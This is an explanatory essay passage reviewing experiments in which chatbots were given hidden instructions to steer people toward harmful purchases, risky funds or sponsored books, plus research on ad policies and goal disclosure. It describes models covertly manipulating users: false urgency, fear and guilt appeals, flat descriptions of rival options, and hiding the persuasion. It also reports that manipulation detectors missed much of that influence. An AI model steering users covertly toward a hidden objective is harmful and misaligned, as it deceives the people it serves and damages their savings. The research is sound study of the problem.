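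In the Korean experiment, two models from one company were given the same table. One most often recommended putting 60% into high-risk products, and the other 20%. Those answers came up in only 32 and 16 of 100 attempts, respectively, so the average gap may have been smaller. Still, a company that replaces one model with another could change the risk in many people's savings without intending to or even making a mistake, and few users would notice that the model had changed.

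A common tilt can also do good on the same scale, for example if chatbots persuade millions of people to own a cheap, diversified fund instead of a few favorite stocks. Uniformity also makes errors easier to find, because a developer can put the same few thousand questions to the old and new versions of a model and compare the recommended equity shares before release. The questions should come from ordinary users, as Choukhmane and colleagues' did, because carefully written prompts alone would have missed much of the poor advice on job loss and retirement.

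## Chatbots instructed to push a hidden goal

The Korean savers moved about 37% of the way between two recommendations, although neither model had a stake in their choice. A company can give a chatbot a stake by adding instructions that users don't see, for example to promote a certain fund. The user then receives what looks like ordinary advice. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone toward an objective hidden from them.

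Schwab also allegedly hid its reason for holding clients' cash, but it gave every client the same explanation, whereas a chatbot can answer each user's objections as they come up. If a user thinks a fund's fee is too high, the chatbot can defend the fee, and if she says she is nervous, it can emphasize whatever makes the fund look safe. Even if everything it tells her is true, she has no way of knowing that it is working for the fund's owner.

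In the experiments on chatbots with hidden goals, researchers write the hidden instructions themselves, so the results show what such instructions can do but not how often companies use them.

### Shopping advice with a hidden objective

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 116 people financial tasks and 117 people emotional ones. In the financial tasks, which involved purchases rather than investments, participants read about a made-up shopper's needs and budget, then compared four unnamed fitness trackers, weight-loss medicines or online clothing shops. One option suited the shopper. The others resembled a scam, exceeded her budget, or had a low starting price followed by expensive subscription fees. The emotional tasks described problems such as a conflict with a friend and offered one constructive response and three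 harmful ones.

Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. The first was neutral and had instructions to help the user. The second had a hidden goal of steering the user toward one harmful option, and the third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics. All three had the participant's personality-test results.

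| Outcome | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: shifted to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: favored the best option afterward | 48% | 15% | 16% |
| Emotional: shifted to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: favored the best option afterward | 66% | 37% | 40% |

The paper's abstract gives different financial figures (35.8% for the neutral chatbot and 62.3% for the hidden goal), but its detailed results match the table. The shifts also include people who moved from one harmful option to another and may have been no worse off. The share who ended up favoring the best option is not affected by such moves, and the gap on that measure is still large.

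Participants' initial preferences were weak, which helps explain why so many switched. Before talking to the chatbot with a hidden goal, they rated the best financial option 6.4 out of 10 and the promoted one 5.5. Afterward, the best option's rating fell to 5.8 and the promoted one's rose to 7.0. Participants were choosing unbranded products for an imaginary shopper, and their pay didn't depend on the choice, so they had little reason to resist. People would probably be harder to persuade when spending their own money.

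Few participants seemed suspicious. In written comments about the financial tasks, 13% of those with the hidden-goal chatbot mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, as did 29% of those whose chatbot also had the list of tactics. The researchers didn't ask about this directly, so others may have had doubts they didn't mention. Still, 87% of the hidden-goal group described their chatbot as helpful.

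### Google DeepMind's investment task

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment, in which Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Of these, 3,309 did a financial task, and the rest discussed public policy or health supplements.

In the financial task, people believed they were testing an investment platform. They divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in local currency, between a steady fund of large companies and a risky fund of young technology companies. They then received a one-sided case for one of the funds and divided the money again. A third of the participants read the case on a set of cards. The others discussed the funds with a chatbot that had a hidden goal of promoting one of them. One version of the chatbot was told to use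 manipulative tactics, while the other was told not to deceive people or invent facts.

| Outcome in the financial task | Cards | Covert goal | Covert goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched main fund, among people who had favored the other one | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Moved at least halfway to putting everything in the promoted fund, among everyone else | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Invested some of a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
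| Asked to see a professional adviser about the strategy | 17% | 19% | 20% |

Both chatbots changed allocations far more than the cards did. But the chatbots differed from the cards both in having a hidden goal and in holding a conversation, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the chatbots were most effective in finance and least effective in health. Part of that difference comes from the cards. Among people who were undecided or already leaned toward the promoted option, the health cards produced a large move in 58% and the finance cards in only 17%. The chatbots produced one slightly more often in health (50% and 59%) than in finance.

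The bonus is the closest the experiment comes to testing a decision with real money. Participants could keep an extra $1 or invest it in the strategy they had just chosen, which they believed could double it, return it or halve it. If the odds of doubling and halving were 50% each, a dollar invested would return $1.25 on average, so investing was arguably sensible. The measure also counts people who invested in the fund the chatbot wasn't promoting. The result therefore shows that talking to a chatbot made people more willing to act on their decision, but it doesn't show that they risked money on the fund it was told to promote.

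The chatbots made no significant difference to the last outcome, which came closer to people's actual savings because the adviser would have helped them apply the strategy to their own finances.

### Tactics used and minds changed

A model that often uses manipulative tactics does not necessarily persuade more people than one that rarely does. Akbulut and colleagues measured tactics and persuasion separately, though they counted tactics only in the conversations about public policy. A second AI model checked each reply for eight tactics, including false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt.

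At least one tactic was detected in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot instructed to use tactics and in 8.8% of replies from the other. Yet on policy, the two chatbots changed the minds of nearly the same share of people who were opposed, about 49% and 46%, compared with 31% for the cards. In finance, the instruction to use tactics made a significant difference to only one of the four outcomes, the large moves among people who were undecided or already leaned toward the promoted fund.

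The 8.8% also matters, since it means a covert goal alone was enough to produce some manipulative replies. The count is rough, though, because the AI judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult ones.

People who received appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their minds. This doesn't prove that such appeals backfire, since the model may have used them mostly on people who were already resisting.

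Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found a similar disconnect in everyday advice. They had 1,035 people talk with a chatbot about questions such as whether to start investing. In most versions, the chatbot had a hidden aim. They then scored the conversations with four existing methods for detecting manipulation, and the scores did not correlate with how far people's beliefs moved. A company that screened its chatbot's replies for manipulative language would catch some behavior worth stopping, but it would learn little about how much the chatbot influences people.

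None of these studies compares manipulation with honest persuasion, because even the chatbots without special tactics concealed their goals. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines a related question, whether an argument has to be true to persuade. Chatbots argued for right or wrong answers to questions about physics, probability and logic. Right answers had an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their own answers. The questions were hard, and students in a preliminary test got 47% of them right when choosing between two options. Participants therefore had little knowledge to test the arguments against, like many savers comparing two funds.

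On this evidence, adding manipulative tactics to a fluent, one-sided argument makes it only slightly more persuasive. Honest arguments have no clear advantage either, so this finding is less reassuring than it may seem.

### Sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested the most likely commercial use of a hidden goal. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book they expected to receive from a catalog of 5,495. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", so about 20% of participants would have picked a sponsored book by chance. Participants who used a chatbot talked to one of five leading models.

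The last column shows what share of the books people named as promoted really were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Identified them correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
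| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search engine with a chatbot had no significant effect, much as giving a robo-advisor a humanlike name and manner did little to increase its influence. Instructing the chatbot to persuade did have an effect, and all five models were about equally persuasive when given that instruction.

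The models praised the sponsored books, but sales were more closely linked to how they treated the other books. They added caveats to those or described them briefly and flatly. This is hard to notice, because a user who reads a dull description can't tell that a fair one would have interested her. Only 22% of people whose chatbot had plain instructions to persuade reported any bias, though those who did could usually tell which books it had favored.

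When the chatbot hid its persuasion, users chose sponsored options about a third less often and detection fell by roughly half. A company worried about its reputation might still prefer to hide it.

The labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the labels could have prevented as many as 12 sponsored choices in every 100. The researchers tested the labels in a separate study, a few weeks after the unlabeled version. The results don't prove that labels are useless, but more than half of the people who saw them still chose a sponsored book.

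Participants could then swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences among the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuaded participants really wanted their books. The test is weak, because most people in every group chose the dollar, even though the catalog's average price was $7.40. Once participants learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book, in the groups whose chatbots had tried to persuade them.

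The sponsored books were also no worse than the others on average, because the researchers picked them at random. But a fund company would have the strongest reason to promote its most profitable funds, which are often the most expensive for investors.

### How assistants carry advertising now

Advertising has already reached the major assistants, in a more restrained form. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. Ads can appear on the Free and Go plans, but not on the Plus, Pro, business or education plans, or on accounts OpenAI identifies as belonging to people under 18. The company matches ads to the topic of the conversation.

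In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and are labeled as sponsored and visually separate from the answer. Free users can turn ads off, but they then get fewer daily messages. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended ads to AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries, on desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December.

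If OpenAI keeps its promise, its ads are more like the neutral listings in the book experiment, which had little effect, than the persuasive chatbot in that experiment. Users can't tell from their own conversations whether OpenAI is keeping it. An outside researcher could ask the same questions from accounts with and without ads and count how often advertisers' products appear in the answers.

Sponsors would have many chances to promote their products in financial answers. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 mentioned high-yield savings accounts in 59% of its answers, although only 3.5% of people's prompts mentioned them, and that its advice often named specific products and providers. A user who never asked which bank to use would be unlikely to notice if the chatbot had replaced one bank with a sponsor's.

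Models also seem to follow such instructions. In earlier research that *Just Ask for a Table* describes, most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when their instructions gently favored it. The paper tested ways a user can counter this, such as asking for a comparison table. The most effective request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models and to zero in two OpenAI models. The request takes only one sentence, but a user has to suspect a problem before she thinks of writing it.

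### Disclosing the goal

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether this disclosure protects people from persuasion. They had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy issue with a chatbot that used facts and evidence to argue for one side and was instructed not to reveal its aim.

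| What participants learned beforehand | Average shift toward the chatbot's side, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 points |
| That it was an AI | 13.1 points |
| That it was an AI, what it would argue for, and its instructions | 6.3 points |

At least 98% of people in every group knew they had been talking to a chatbot, so the AI label added no new information. Disclosing the chatbot's goal and instructions halved its influence. Because the chatbot behaved identically in all three groups, this is good evidence that about half of its influence depended on concealment. However, the disclosure included the instruction to hide the goal, which may have annoyed people more than the goal itself.

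It is less clear why the "Sponsored" labels on the books did so little, because those participants had also read that the chatbot would promote certain products. One possible reason is that the label described the book, while the policy disclosure quoted the chatbot's instructions and so warned people about everything it would say. The outcomes also differ, since a person who discounts a chatbot's argument about policy can still like the sound of a book it recommends.

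A comparable disclosure for financial advice would be "this assistant has instructions to recommend our own funds". Nobody has tested such a disclosure on investors. It would work only if companies told the truth, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect its effect to fade as people get used to it. It may also make people discount good arguments along with bad ones, since the chatbot in their experiment was supposed to rely on facts.

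### Comparing hidden goals with ordinary advice

The shifts in these experiments look much larger than the Korean pass-through of 37%, but they measure different things. The Korean study measured how far people moved, while the DeepMind study counted how many crossed a line. Suppose a chatbot argues for putting everything into the risky fund, and a user who holds 30% there moves 37% of the way:

30% + 0.37 × (100% − 30%) = 56%

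Her main fund has changed, so she counts as having switched, as would anyone who started with more than 21% in that fund. Ordinary advice with an extreme recommendation could therefore produce a switching rate as high as the 62% or 65% that DeepMind found. A hidden goal may not make a chatbot much more persuasive, but it determines which way the chatbot pushes users, and it can push them all the same way.

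Without an assigned goal, a chatbot may push users very little. In the charity experiment from *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, ChatGPT favored donating the whole £97 every time the researchers asked it directly. In conversation, it suggested only £37 on average, close to what human advisers suggested, apparently because it adapted to the user's own view. This may help explain why its advice had no significant effect on donations, though an effect of up to £10 is within the margin of error.

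Participants in that experiment also rated advisers who agreed with them as less manipulative. A user might therefore be less suspicious of a chatbot that flatters her before recommending a sponsor's product than of one that disagrees with her.

Nobody has yet shown that a chatbot with a hidden goal can get people to move their real savings. Sabour and colleagues used imaginary purchases, and participants in the other experiments had at most a few dollars or a book at stake. None of these buying and investing studies followed people after the session. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite research in which chatbots' effects on political attitudes sometimes lasted for weeks. But an investment usually requires a further step, such as opening an account, which gives people time to reconsider.

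People might also learn from experience to distrust a bad adviser, but only if they find out when it is wrong. When Jones and colleagues revealed the correct answer after each conversation, participants followed a consistently wrong chatbot 21% of the time and a consistently right one 67% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%. Investors are closer to the situation without feedback, because market swings can hide the cost of an expensive fund or of holding too much cash.
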